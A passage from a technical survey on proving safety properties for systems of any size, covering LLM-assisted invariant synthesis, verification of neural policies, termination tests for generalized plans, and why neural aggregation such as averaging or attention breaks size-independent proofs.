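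Their introductory example is a protocol in which nodes vote on whether to commit a transaction. A coordinator announces the outcome, and any node may crash. They first asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, for a complete invariant and returned a counterexample after every failure. All 44 attempts failed. Most of the clauses were sensible, but the model often included the claim that the coordinator signals an abort only if some node has not voted yes. That is false, because a node can vote yes and then crash. One wrong clause invalidates the whole invariant, and the counterexample does not show which clause is wrong. The same model solved the problem in 171 seconds with two requests when IC3 queried it for one exclusion at a time.

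On 29 distributed protocols, with a limit of ten minutes for most and two hours for the two hardest, Cao and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Invariants found |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO | 26 of 29 |
| Endive, which combines hand-written building blocks | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 of 29 |
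| SWISS, which enumerates candidates from templates | 17 of 29 |

IC3Syn checks invariants only on finite instances, so Cao and colleagues used TLAPS, a proof checker, to prove all 29 of its invariants for protocols of every size. The hardest protocol governs how servers in the MongoDB database replace one another and change their configuration. Finding its invariant took 75 minutes, and the proof runs to over 3,000 lines, none of which a human wrote directly. Three of the invariant's clauses have the form "for every quorum there is a server".

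These counts are better evidence of soundness than of how well the tool would do on a new protocol. Most of the protocols come from public benchmark collections, so the model's training data may have included their invariants or similar ones. That cannot make a checked proof wrong, but it could inflate the success rate. The score for the model alone is from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

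Another way to ease the search is to split the proof into steps, so that no single large invariant is needed. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) combines steps that reason forwards from the start with steps that reason backwards from the bad states. For Raft and several versions of Paxos, two families of protocols that let servers agree on a value, these steps need simpler conditions than the standard single-invariant proofs. The method is not guaranteed to give the same benefit for other protocols.

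### When a network chooses the action

All these protocols follow written rules, and a proof of preservation checks the rules case by case. If a neural policy π chooses the action, preservation means that whenever a state s satisfies I, so does every state that can follow s when the agent takes the action π(observation of s). The proof then has to establish facts about the trained weights.

How much must be proved about the network depends on the rest of the system. If the network in a charging robot only chooses among the three legal moves, the earlier proof applies unchanged, because it covered every legal move. The lock then guarantees safety however badly the network was trained. If the lock is only a signal, and nothing physically prevents a robot from driving into an occupied bay, the second case of the proof requires the network to score "wait" above "enter" whenever the lock is taken.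 When the network's only inputs are the robot's own state and the lock, one evaluation, for a waiting robot and a taken lock, is enough to check this for every n. If the network also reads the positions of the other robots, the number of inputs grows with the fleet, and the requirement must hold for a vast or infinite set of combinations of input values.

Solvers can handle this requirement when the number of inputs is fixed. In a network whose units output max(0, z), each unit either outputs zero or passes on its weighted sum z. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is a linear function, and linear inequalities describe it exactly. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units each has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of zero and nonzero units. Solvers rule out most of these without checking each one, but running times still rise steeply with the size of the network because there are so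 many combinations.

Checking an invariant takes less computation because it involves only one step. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) explain in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* that a direct search for an unsafe run of L steps needs L copies of the network in one formula, while a single-step check needs one. The methods below use such checks to prove safety over unlimited time, but only for a system of fixed size.

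### Unlimited time for a single controller

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) presented the first method for proving that a neural network keeps a physical system safe forever. The method starts with the set of possible initial states and repeatedly computes a set that contains every state reachable in one more step. If a new set lies entirely inside the union of the earlier ones, the system can never leave that union. If the union also contains no unsafe state, it is an inductive invariant.

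Exact reachable sets soon become too complicated, so the method encloses them in polyhedra whose faces point in directions chosen beforehand. In one test, a car follows another that travels at a constant 28 metres per second. The network can only accelerate or brake, and a state is bad if the distance between the cars has fallen to zero. With boxes, the enclosure was so loose that it included a crash. Octagons tracked the distance but also the cars' positions along the road. Since both cars keep moving forward, every set contained new positions and the computation never converged. Polyhedra that tracked distance and relative speed but not position solved the problem, though a person had to choose their directions.

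Within a limit of 300 seconds, Bacci and colleagues proved safety for:

| System | State variables | Policies proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 11 of 11 |
| Car following, exact observations | 6 | 20 of 22 |
| Car following, observation error up to 0.05 | 6 | 5 of 22 |
| Pole balanced on a cart, time step 0.001 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Pole balanced on a cart, time step 0.02 | 4 | 3 of 6 |

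The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. A policy without a proof may still be safe, since the enclosure may have been too loose or the time too short. The drop from 20 proofs to 5 therefore shows that small sensor errors make policies much harder to prove safe, but not how many policies would crash.

### Planning with a fixed number of blocks

Policy predicate abstraction applies the same idea to planning problems, where the state consists of integers within fixed limits. It groups states by the truth values of a list of predicates, which are simple comparisons such as x ≤ 7, and treats each group as one abstract state. One abstract state leads to another if the network would take a step from at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If none of the abstract states reachable from the start contains a bad state, together they form an inductive invariant.

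The 2023 version finds the predicates automatically. It starts with none, so at first nearly everything appears reachable. When it finds an abstract path to a bad state, it tries to follow that path in the real system. This may fail because the environment does not allow a step or because the network selects a different action. Either way, the method adds predicates that separate the states it had wrongly grouped. With finitely many states, the process eventually ends with a proof of safety or a real unsafe run.

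Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies, proved 14 safe, showed 6 to be unsafe, and reached no answer for 7 within twelve hours. General-purpose model checkers found unsafe runs but did not prove a single policy safe. The problems in which a crane must not leave too many blocks on the table came in three sizes, each with separately trained networks:

| Blocks | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | No answer | Time for one of the smallest networks |
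|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 s |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 255 s |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 29,156 s |

Adding two blocks multiplied the time in the last column by about 30, and adding two more multiplied it by more than 100. The other policies solved an eight-tile sliding puzzle and a truck delivery problem.

Actions often have uncertain outcomes. The 2023 version considers every possible outcome but ignores how likely each one is. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. These bounds assume the worst starting state and the worst outcome of every choice that has no known probabilities.

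The new version completed its analysis on 16 of 32 problems, again with four to eight blocks, eight tiles or a truck. For a network with two layers of 64 units and four blocks, it placed the probability between 0.17 and 0.19 after about two hours. For four of the five policies with eight blocks, it showed that the probability was at least 0.95. On all four truck problems, it ran out of time or memory after narrowing the probability only to between 0.1 and 1, a range too wide to be very informative. These probabilities apply only to versions of the problems that Vinzent and colleagues modified so that chance events, such as a block dropping onto the table, can lead to a bad state.

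### Agents with memory

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Its actions depend on this memory as well as on its current observation, so an invariant must describe both the environment and the hidden state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* uses invariants over pairs of environment state and hidden state. One method for building them starts with the initial pairs and adds successors until no new pairs appear. The other starts with all conceivable pairs and applies the step repeatedly until every remaining pair satisfies the safety property.

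The method proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units always keeps a pole within given angles and its cart near the centre of the track. It did so for four angle limits, in under 12 seconds each. A network with one layer of 16 units failed at all four angle limits, and some checks of a network with 32 units exceeded the 10,000-second time limit. The guarantees apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the pole's motion.

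Such a proof covers observation histories of any length, because the network compresses each history into a hidden state of fixed length. A policy that rereads its entire history has no such summary. This reasoning does not extend to the number of agents. The tests with several agents used two or four and covered at most nine time steps.

None of these methods for neural policies covers every number of objects or agents. Each fixes the list of state variables before the analysis begins, and an extra block or robot adds variables and usually network inputs. The proofs for four and six blocks concern different networks. Vinzent and colleagues described support for graph neural networks, which can take any number of objects as input, as a major remaining step.

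## General plans that solve every instance of a domain

Each of Vinzent and colleagues' proofs covers one fixed number of blocks. Researchers in generalized planning look for a single policy that works for any number of blocks, and they can often prove that it does. These policies are usually short lists of rules or small programs, which makes them much easier to reason about than neural networks.

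### Rules that do not mention particular objects

A planning domain describes a kind of problem without fixing the objects in it. In Blocksworld, a standard example, a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks on a table. The domain defines relations, such as one block being on another, and actions, such as picking up a block with nothing on it. An instance adds the actual blocks, a starting arrangement and a goal. Since there can be any number of blocks, the domain has infinitely many instances.

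A general policy relies on features, which are numbers or truth values that a program computes from a state in the same way at every problem size. The policy cannot list an action for every state, because each additional block creates new states. One example of a feature is the number of blocks on the table. Whether block 7 is on block 3 does not qualify, because an instance with fewer than seven blocks has no block 7.

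Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, work through the task of clearing a block x, which means removing everything above it. They use two features. H is true when the hand is holding a block, and n(x), or n for short, is the number of blocks above x. The hand starts out empty, and the policy has two rules:

- If H is false and n > 0, pick up the top block above x. This makes H true and lowers n.
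- If H is true and n > 0, put the block down somewhere that is not above x. This makes H false and leaves n unchanged.

With three blocks above x, the hand picks up, puts down, picks up, puts down and picks up. The value of n goes from 3 to 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, so x is clear after five steps. In general, the policy needs 2n − 1 steps, where n is the starting value. The two rules alternate. The first lowers the value by one and the second never raises it, so it reaches zero after n pick-ups. The argument doesn't depend on the total number of blocks or the arrangement of the other towers, so it covers every instance.

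The second rule must specify where the block may go. Bonet and Geffner (2025) point out in *Learning General Policies From Examples* that if this rule allowed n to change, the hand could keep picking up the same block and putting it back above x forever.

### Numbers that a policy can only compare with zero

The proof used only that n is either zero or positive, and that n cannot keep falling forever unless it sometimes rises. Qualitative numerical planning models planning with just this information. Its variables are never negative, an action can raise or lower them by an unspecified amount, and a policy can test only whether a variable is zero. The model also requires every change to be at least some fixed amount ε > 0, except when a variable drops to zero. This rules out a variable that halves forever without reaching zero. For features that count objects, ε can be 1.

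A policy with k features can therefore distinguish at most 2ᵏ situations, however many objects there are. Bonet and Geffner point out that an algorithm can always tell whether a plan exists in this qualitative version of planning, but that no algorithm can when actions change numbers by exact amounts.

The situations and the steps between them form the policy graph. For clearing a block, it has three nodes:

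- hand empty, n > 0
- hand full, n > 0
- hand full, n = 0, which is the goal

A pick-up leads from the first node to the second or the third, depending on whether any blocks are left above x. Putting the block down leads from the second node back to the first. This small graph represents every instance, but it contains a loop between the first two nodes, and the arrows alone don't rule out repeating that loop forever.

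### The Sieve test

Siddharth Srivastava and others introduced a test called Sieve in 2011 to determine whether such loops must end. In Bonet and Geffner's version, it works as follows:

1. Draw the policy graph, with a node for each situation the policy can reach and an arrow for each possible step.
2. Find the strongly connected parts of the graph. These are groups of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other, so each loop lies inside one of them.
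3. Choose a part and a feature that some step in the part decreases and no step in it increases. Delete all steps in the part that decrease this feature.
4. Return to step 2 with the remaining arrows. Stop when there are no loops left, or when no part has a suitable feature.

If all the loops disappear, Sieve accepts the policy as terminating. In the Blocksworld example, the loop consists of picking up a block, which lowers n, and putting it down, which leaves n unchanged. Sieve deletes the pick-up, which removes the loop, so it accepts the policy.

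Sieve can also handle loops inside loops. Suppose a worker has X unopened crates and Y items on a bench. The worker puts the items away one at a time and opens another crate whenever the bench is empty. Opening a crate lowers X but raises Y, so Sieve cannot start with Y. No step raises X, so Sieve first deletes the steps that open crates. None of the remaining steps raises Y, so Sieve can then delete the steps that put items away, which leaves no loop. The work therefore always ends, although how long it takes can't be known in advance because a crate may contain any number of items.

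According to *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021), the order of Sieve's deletions does not affect the result. Sieve's running time grows polynomially with the number of nodes, which can double with each additional feature but does not grow with the number of objects.

### What acceptance and rejection mean

Sieve is sound, meaning that every policy it accepts terminates. Suppose an accepted policy had an endless run. The steps that occur infinitely often in that run would all lie in one strongly connected part. The first of these steps that Sieve deletes must decrease some feature that no step in the part increases. From some point on, the run therefore never increases this feature. If its value is v at that point, it can decrease only about v/ε more times before it reaches zero. But the run decreases it infinitely often, which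 is a contradiction, so no endless run exists.

Sieve is also complete for qualitative changes, so it accepts every policy that terminates. If it stops with a loop left over, every feature that decreases in the remaining part also increases somewhere in it. We can then construct an endless run by making each increase large enough to cover all the decreases before the next increase.

Real actions usually change features by exact amounts. For example, picking up a block lowers n by one. If Sieve accepts a policy, the policy is still guaranteed to terminate, because every run with exact changes is also a possible run with qualitative changes. However, a rejection no longer means that an endless run exists. Suppose a robot repeatedly removes two blocks from a tower and then puts one back. The tower loses one block per round, so the robot must eventually stop. Sieve still rejects the policy, because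 the loop both raises and lowers the height of the tower.

No improvement to the test could remove this gap entirely. Srivastava (2022), in *Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning*, explains that with exact changes, deciding whether a plan terminates is as hard as the halting problem, because the numbers can then store the contents of a Turing machine's tape, as in the counter machines described earlier. Srivastava's own test breaks a plan into a hierarchy of simpler plans and combines their termination arguments. It handles many plans that earlier methods could not, but it too must miss some terminating plans.

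### Three separate claims about a plan

A policy that never does anything terminates at once, so termination is only part of what a general plan has to achieve. A proof that a plan works in every instance must establish three things:

- The policy terminates.
- It never gets stuck. In every state it reaches before the goal, it has a next step, and it never enters a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach.
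- The abstraction is faithful, so that the features change in every real instance as the rules say they do.

In the abstract problem, the second claim is easy to check. Bonet and Geffner prove that a policy solves a qualitative problem exactly when it terminates and every node it can reach has a path to the goal. A computer can search the finite graph for these paths. In the Blocksworld graph, one pick-up can lead from the first node to the goal, and the second node leads back to the first.

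Neither check involves actual blocks, so both could succeed for an abstraction that describes the domain wrongly. The third claim therefore needs its own proof. Bonet and Geffner call an abstract action sound if, in every reachable state of every instance where its precondition holds, some real action changes the features in the way the abstract action describes. Picking up a block above x is sound because, whenever the hand is empty and n > 0, the tower has a top block above x, and picking it up lowers n by one.

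One of their own examples contains an action that fails the test. For the task of clearing x, they gave a planner two further actions, one that puts a block back above x and one that picks up a block from elsewhere. In the abstraction, the second action needs only an empty hand. But if all the blocks form a single tower and some are above x, the only block the hand can pick up is above x, so the abstract action is available when no real action corresponds to it. The planner found a policy in 0.08 seconds, and the policy still works in every instance because it never uses the faulty action.

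The error is more serious when the goal is to put x on top of another block y. The abstraction for this task counts the blocks above x and the blocks above y separately, and each pick-up lowers only one of the counts. But if x and y are in the same tower, picking up a block above both of them lowers both counts. Bonet and Geffner therefore restrict this abstraction to instances where x and y start in different towers and stay there until the goal is reached.

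A suitable abstraction always exists if any feature is allowed. For example, a policy could use a single feature, the number of steps in the shortest plan from the current state to the goal, and a single rule, to lower that number. This policy solves every solvable instance of every domain, but computing the feature requires solving the planning problem first. Bonet and Geffner therefore suggest limiting features to those computable in polynomial time.

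### Checking the abstraction automatically

Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, built a program that proves an abstraction faithful for all instances of a domain. A person supplies the real domain, the abstraction and a definition of each feature. The program then generates logical statements and passes them to Z3, a widely used automatic solver. The statements say that:

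- every real starting state fits the abstract starting conditions;
- an abstract action is available exactly when the real actions that implement it are;
- those real actions change the features as the abstraction describes;
- any real state that satisfies the abstract goal also satisfies the real one.

As with inductive invariants, the proof covers one step at a time and doesn't fix the number of objects. It is hard to describe in the proof which states are reachable, so the user also supplies state constraints, which are facts that hold in all reachable states. For example, in Blocksworld, no block rests on two others. The program uses these constraints without proving them, so a false one would undermine the result.

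Counting and the relation "above" make Blocksworld awkward for a logical solver. To prove that an action raises a count by one, the program proves that exactly one object gains the counted property and no object loses it. This statement contains no numbers and means the same at every problem size. "Above" is difficult because it follows a chain of blocks of any length, and first-order logic, the language the solver uses, cannot define such a relation from "on" alone. The program therefore adds "above" as a new relation and gives the solver facts about it, for example that if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c.

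The program verified all seven abstractions that Cui and colleagues tried, in 3.5 to 10.2 seconds each. The tasks included clearing a block, putting one block on another, moving balls between rooms, delivering goods and walking to the corner of a grid of any size. These domains are simple, and the designers expected their abstractions to be correct. The method also requires each abstract action to have only one possible outcome, change a count by exactly one and correspond to a sequence of real actions without loops. So it would not cover a crane that might drop a block.

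### Checking programs with exact arithmetic

Some plans are easier to write as programs than as rules. For example, to put block x on block y when they are in different towers, a program can remove blocks from above y until none are left, do the same for x, and then put x on y. *Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks such programs for infinitely many starting states. Unlike Sieve, the method uses the exact amount by which each action changes a number.

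The method checks three properties: the program terminates, every action is legal when the program calls it, and the program ends in a goal state. The third property requires the program to reach the goal only if it finishes without an illegal action, so a program that never finishes satisfies it trivially.

Fang and colleagues translate the program into formulas that relate the values before and after each part of it. In general, no algorithm can decide what follows from these formulas. The problem becomes decidable if the program has no if-statements or nested loops, its actions always have the same effects, and each loop changes its counter one unit at a time. The number of passes through a loop is then a simple expression in the starting values, and the loop can be replaced by its overall effect.

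Let p and q be the numbers of blocks above x and y at the start. The check then proceeds as follows:

1. The first loop removes one block from y's tower per pass, so it ends after q passes, provided q ≥ 0. Before pass k + 1 there are q − k blocks left above y. This number is positive for every k below q, so each removal is legal.
2. The second loop ends after p passes for the same reason.
3. Both counts are now zero, so the hand can legally put x on y, which is the goal.

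The program therefore works for all p and q, and the proof uses only addition and comparison of whole numbers. Such formulas belong to linear integer arithmetic, where algorithms can decide whether a formula is true.

In the experiments, another tool wrote candidate programs for 47 problems by generalizing from two to five solved examples. For 31 of the problems, at least one candidate had the required form. The method checked each of these candidates within a second, including one of length 541. Most were correct. For a problem called Hall-A, the programs derived from two, three or four examples terminated without making an illegal move but missed the goal from some starting states. The program derived from five examples was correct. For Childsnack, a planning domain about serving sandwiches, even the program derived from five examples failed to finish legally from every starting state.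 With five examples, 29 of the 31 problems had a verified program.

These proofs concern the numerical description of a problem. If that description left out the possibility that x and y share a tower, the method would certify a program that fails on real blocks. A full guarantee also needs a proof that the description is faithful. Cui and colleagues automated such a proof for qualitative abstractions. Both checks could also apply to plans written by language models.

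### Learning rules that cannot loop

People designed most of the features and rules described so far. Bonet and Geffner's 2025 paper presents a method for learning them from examples. Their learner produces only policies that terminate, so no separate termination test is necessary.

It guarantees this by building stratified policies, in which the features have ranks. A feature has the lowest rank if no rule raises it or no rule lowers it, since it must then eventually stop changing. A higher-ranked feature can change in only one direction during any period when some lower-ranked feature stays constant, so it must settle once the lower-ranked features have settled. Every rule must change at least one feature, so the policy cannot run forever.

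One example is a robot that carries balls from room A to room B. Its policy uses three features: the number n of balls in room A, the number m of balls the robot is holding, and whether the robot is in room A. The robot picks up balls in A, moves to B when holding a ball, drops balls in B, and returns to A when holding nothing. No rule raises n, so n has the lowest rank. While n stays the same, the robot cannot pick up a ball in A, so m can only fall. While m stays the same, the robot can change rooms at most once, because it leaves A only with a ball and returns only without one.

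This test is slightly stricter than Sieve and rejects some policies that do terminate. However, its running time does not grow exponentially with the number of features, so it is practical to use when choosing among very many candidate features.

The learner works in these steps:

1. Generate a large pool of features by combining the relations in the domain, for example "the number of blocks above the target block".
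2. Have an ordinary planner solve a training instance, and record its steps as good examples.
3. Choose a small set of simple features such that every good step changes at least one of them and every known bad step differs from each good step. The features must also tell goal states apart from other states and allow a stratified policy.
4. Turn the good steps into rules and run them on the training instances. If the policy reaches a state it has no rule for, add the planner's next step as a good example. If it reaches a dead end, add the step that led there as a bad example. Then choose features again.

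Bonet and Geffner tried this on 34 planning domains and obtained policies that solved all the training instances in 20 of them. In 14 of these 20, a single training instance provided all the examples. The feature pools contained up to 262,509 features, while an earlier method that searched for the best combination had handled pools of about 2,000. The following results show how much the domains varied:

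| Domain | Features in pool | States seen in training | Rules learned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, clearing one block | 13,579 | 172 | 2 | 10 seconds |
| Moving balls between rooms | 6,154 | 60 | 4 | 8 seconds |
| Deliveries with one truck | 262,509 | 363 | 8 | 32 minutes |
| Blocksworld, general version | 100,897 | 129 | 24 | 3.6 hours |
| Sokoban puzzle with one stone | 115,214 | 67 | 50 | 7.8 hours |

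The paper describes the method as handling problems with millions of states, meaning the states reachable in the training instances, such as those with ten blocks. The learner can handle instances of this size because it looks at only a tiny fraction of these states. The Sokoban policy needs 50 rules to solve just eight training instances, and Bonet and Geffner describe it as highly overfitted.

In three of the 14 failed domains, the learner ran out of time after twelve hours. In the other 11, some necessary step changed none of the features in the pool. Bonet and Geffner believe that a larger pool would not help in most of these cases. Their method of combining relations can express only features definable in a logic with two variables and counting, a limit shared with standard graph neural networks. The learner could handle package deliveries with one truck or one package, for example,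 but not the full delivery domain.

### Where learned policies fail on larger instances

Bonet and Geffner also tested 14 of the learned policies on much larger instances. The general Blocksworld policy was learned from instances with 10 blocks and tested on instances with 20 to 45. When a policy had no applicable rule, a short search looked ahead for a state that the rules allowed. Ten policies solved every instance without the search. Three more, the general Blocksworld policy and two policies for sliding-tile puzzles, solved every instance but needed the search in some states. The puzzle policies were learned on a 3 × 3 board and needed the search only on boards from 4 × 4 to 6 × 6. The Childsnack policy solved only 41.7% of its 120 test instances, even with the search.

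In every failure, the policy gets stuck. A learned policy can't loop forever, because the form of its rules guarantees termination in every instance. But the learner checks only on the training instances that the policy always has a next step and avoids dead ends, and this may not hold on larger ones. A guarantee still requires a proof that the policy never gets stuck at any size. A person can often write this proof by hand for two or four readable rules, as in the example of clearing a block. The proof would be much harder for the 24 rules of the general Blocksworld policy, and the tests show that it would fail for the current rules.

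### Reaching the goal safely

A policy that provably reaches the goal in every instance can still cause harm on the way. The planning literature can be misleading here, because Bonet and Geffner call a policy "safe" if it never enters a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. A policy that breaks a vase while clearing a table can be safe in this sense, because it can still clear the table.

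A correct general plan can be safe in small instances but violate a safety property in large ones. Suppose a policy must clear block x, which is on the table at the bottom of the only tower, with n blocks above it. The table can support at most eight blocks, a limit similar to the one in Vinzent and colleagues' experiments. The policy puts each block it removes directly on the table and finishes when it picks up the last block above x. By then it has put down n − 1 blocks, so with x there are n blocks on the table. The policy is therefore safe when n is at most eight and unsafe when n is larger. It clears x in every case, and Sieve accepts it.

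The features H and n are not enough to detect the problem, because two states can both have an empty hand and two blocks above x while one has five blocks on the table and the other has nine. A safety proof needs a description that includes the number of blocks on the table and a policy that takes this number into account. A better policy puts each removed block on another tower, or on the table if x's tower is the only one.

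A simple inductive invariant of the new policy is that the number of blocks on the table never exceeds two or the starting number, whichever is larger. Picking up a block above x doesn't change this number, because x's tower is still there, and neither does putting a block on another tower. The policy puts a block on the table only when there is a single tower, which raises the number from one to two. The policy is therefore safe for any number of blocks if the table can hold at least two and the starting arrangement is within the limit.

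The learning method could use the same property by treating every step that overloads the table as a bad example. The learned policy would then avoid such steps in the training instances, but showing that it is safe at larger sizes would still require a proof like the one above.

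## Which assumptions fail when the policy is a neural network

The proofs so far are about written rules. In this section, the charging bay has no lock, and every robot uses a trained neural network instead. The network reads one flag per robot, which is 1 if that robot is charging and 0 otherwise, and determines whether a waiting robot drives in. Robots still move one at a time, so the fleet is safe if the network never lets a robot in while any flag is 1. Proving this for every n with a cutoff, an invariant or a general plan depends on six assumptions, and a network can violate each of them.

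### The rule must not drift as the fleet grows

A written guard such as "no other robot is charging" means the same thing in a fleet of any size. Suppose training instead produces the averaging rule from earlier, which lets a robot enter when the average is below 0.1. If one robot is already charging in a fleet of n, the average is 1/n, so the rule fails once the fleet has more than ten robots. Lowering the threshold only raises the fleet size at which the rule fails. With a threshold of 1/N, it passes every test with up to N robots and fails with N + 1.

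Rounding adds a limit that no choice of threshold can remove. If the hardware rounds every value at or below 2⁻¹⁶ to zero, then with 65,536 or more robots, the average is the same whether a bay is occupied or empty.

Attention has the same weakness, but it appears later. Suppose that the occupant's entry scores g points more than every other entry. Its weight is then

e^g / (e^g + n − 1),

and since all other flags are 0, this weight is also the output. For g = 5, e^g is about 148.4. A rule that enters when the output is below one half is therefore safe up to 149 robots and fails from 150. To keep the weight at one half, the gap has to grow like the logarithm of n, reaching 13.8 for a million robots.

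Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this happens in every transformer with a finite vocabulary and ordinary attention over its whole input. After training, the scores stay within fixed bounds, so each entry's share of the attention shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also tested two of Google's Gemma language models on a text of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The highest and lowest scores in an attention head differed by 5.7 points on average in one model and 5.8 in the other. At that spread, no single entry out of 4,000 can receive more than about 8% of the attention. Some heads had spreads of 14 points or more and can stay sharp on far longer inputs.

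The same researchers trained a small attention network on sets of at most 16 items to report the class of the item with the highest priority. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Random guessing among the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time.

Graph networks can lose even more. *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a network merges vectors by averaging or attention, its output converges to a single constant as the graph grows, for several kinds of random graph with independently drawn features. Such a network would give nearly the same output for almost all large fleets of this random kind, even if it had to raise an alarm for some and not for others.

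Good results at the training size do not rule out failure at larger sizes. In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the error rose significantly on larger graphs even though the validation error was effectively zero. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2020) reports that the choice between sum, average and maximum aggregation made no difference for tours of 20 to 50 cities but mattered a great deal for larger ones. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), a network can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on larger graphs because their local structure is different. It is not yet known which properties control the transfer to larger sizes.

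Teams of agents show a similar pattern. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes policies trained with four agents and tested with two to eight. Two designs that accept any team size did much worse at sizes they had not trained on, while a design with attention over a set of agents held up better. But eight agents are too few to expose the weakness of attention, because with eight entries and a gap of 5, the right entry still gets 95% of the weight.

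The simplest repair for the bay is to replace the average of the flags with their maximum, which is 0 when the bay is empty and 1 when it is occupied, for every n. Checking the rule on these two values therefore covers all fleets. An exact sum with a threshold of 0.5 also works. With either change, the network computes the guard "no other robot is charging", and Emerson and Kahlon's theorem again reduces mutual exclusion to a check of two robots.

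Both repairs keep the drawbacks noted earlier: a sum accumulates small errors, and a maximum discards how many inputs share a value. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) describes this loss of information among several others. A policy that uses a maximum therefore could not control entry to a bay with two charging points, where a robot may enter if fewer than two others are charging.

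Attention needs a different remedy, such as multiplying the scores by ln n. The occupant's weight then becomes n^g / (n^g + n − 1), which tends to one if g is greater than 1. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested this kind of scaling on the card game SET, using an attention layer with weights set by hand. The layer had to find two cards on the table that complete a set with a given third card. When its sharpness was fixed at a value tuned for tables of 8 cards, it made errors from 48 cards on. When the sharpness grew with the logarithm of the number of pairs, it made no errors up to 364 cards. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a family of weighting formulas that give low-scoring entries a weight of exactly zero. For α = 2, a score gap of 1 puts all the weight on a single relevant entry, however long the input.

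Sharper attention doesn't help if the scores are slightly wrong. When Mohsenvand repeated the highest-priority experiment, the trained scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range, depending on an item's class. Errors of that size are harmless among 16 items but not among thousands, where the gaps between neighbouring priorities are smaller than the errors. Even with all the weight on the top score, accuracy at 4,096 items was only 36.3%. A layer that compared priorities directly and counted how many rivals outranked each item made mistakes on no more than 0.05% of sets in all ten training runs, at every tested size up to 16,384 items.

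### A newcomer must make no difference to the others

Cutoff proofs move between fleets of different sizes by adding or deleting robots, which works if an idle robot changes nothing for the rest. When a policy averages over the fleet, both steps can fail. In a fleet of eleven, the rule with threshold 0.1 lets a robot into an occupied bay. Deleting the nine idle robots from the record raises the average from 1/11 to 1/2, which makes the entry illegal, so the record is not a valid run of a two-robot fleet. Adding a robot fails if, for example, a charging robot leaves early when more than half the fleet is waiting. It leaves when two of three robots are waiting but stays once an idle fourth is added, so the larger fleet does not reproduce the smaller fleet's behaviour.

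*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) first specifies which larger inputs are equivalent to a given small one, then checks whether the network's output is the same for both. Two kinds of equivalence matter for sets. One adds zeros to the input, which corresponds to adding idle robots. The other repeats every entry the same number of times, which corresponds to copying the whole fleet.

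| Merging operation | Add zeros | Repeat every entry equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Same output if f(0) = 0 | Output can change |
| Average | Output can change | Same output |
| Maximum | Output can change in general, but not for flags of 0 and 1 | Same output |

In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's proof, the added agents all copy agent 1. This repeats some entries more often than others, so an average can change there too.

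The right operation depends on the task. In Levin and colleagues' experiments, averaging worked best for estimating a property of the population the inputs came from, and taking the maximum worked best for finding the point farthest from the origin. Larger inputs can help when the quantity of interest is an average. In *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026), a model fitted to averaged statistics of ten-node graphs became more accurate on larger graphs, which provide better estimates of the same quantities. But the bay's safety depends on one robot, so averaging, which measures that robot's share of the fleet, is the wrong operation.

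### Agents must be interchangeable

Symmetry lets a proof about robots 1 and 2 apply to every pair. This symmetry is preserved by networks that treat their input as a set and by graph networks that receive only the relations between objects, not their names.

A transformer usually adds a position code to each entry so that it can use their order. The code then works like an ID number. The network can learn to ignore the seventh flag in its list, which has the same effect as the clause "robot 7 may ignore the lock". Codes for positions beyond the training length may not have been trained.

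If the agents are language models, their prompts can also make them differ from one another. Cutoff theorems that allow several templates can still cover a fixed number of role prompts, such as one for loaders and one for drivers. They do not cover prompts that give each agent its own name or history, because each new agent may then follow a new program.

Designers can leave out position codes when order has no meaning and restrict them when it does. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) study transformers that accept inputs of any length and use codes that repeat after a fixed number of positions. Any further effect of position on the attention scores depends only on the distance between two entries and disappears beyond a fixed distance. The repeating codes divide the positions into finitely many kinds, like agents copied from a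 fixed number of templates. For one- and two-layer networks of this type, the researchers can replace a long input with a short one that produces nearly the same output, much as a cutoff proof replaces a large fleet with a small one.

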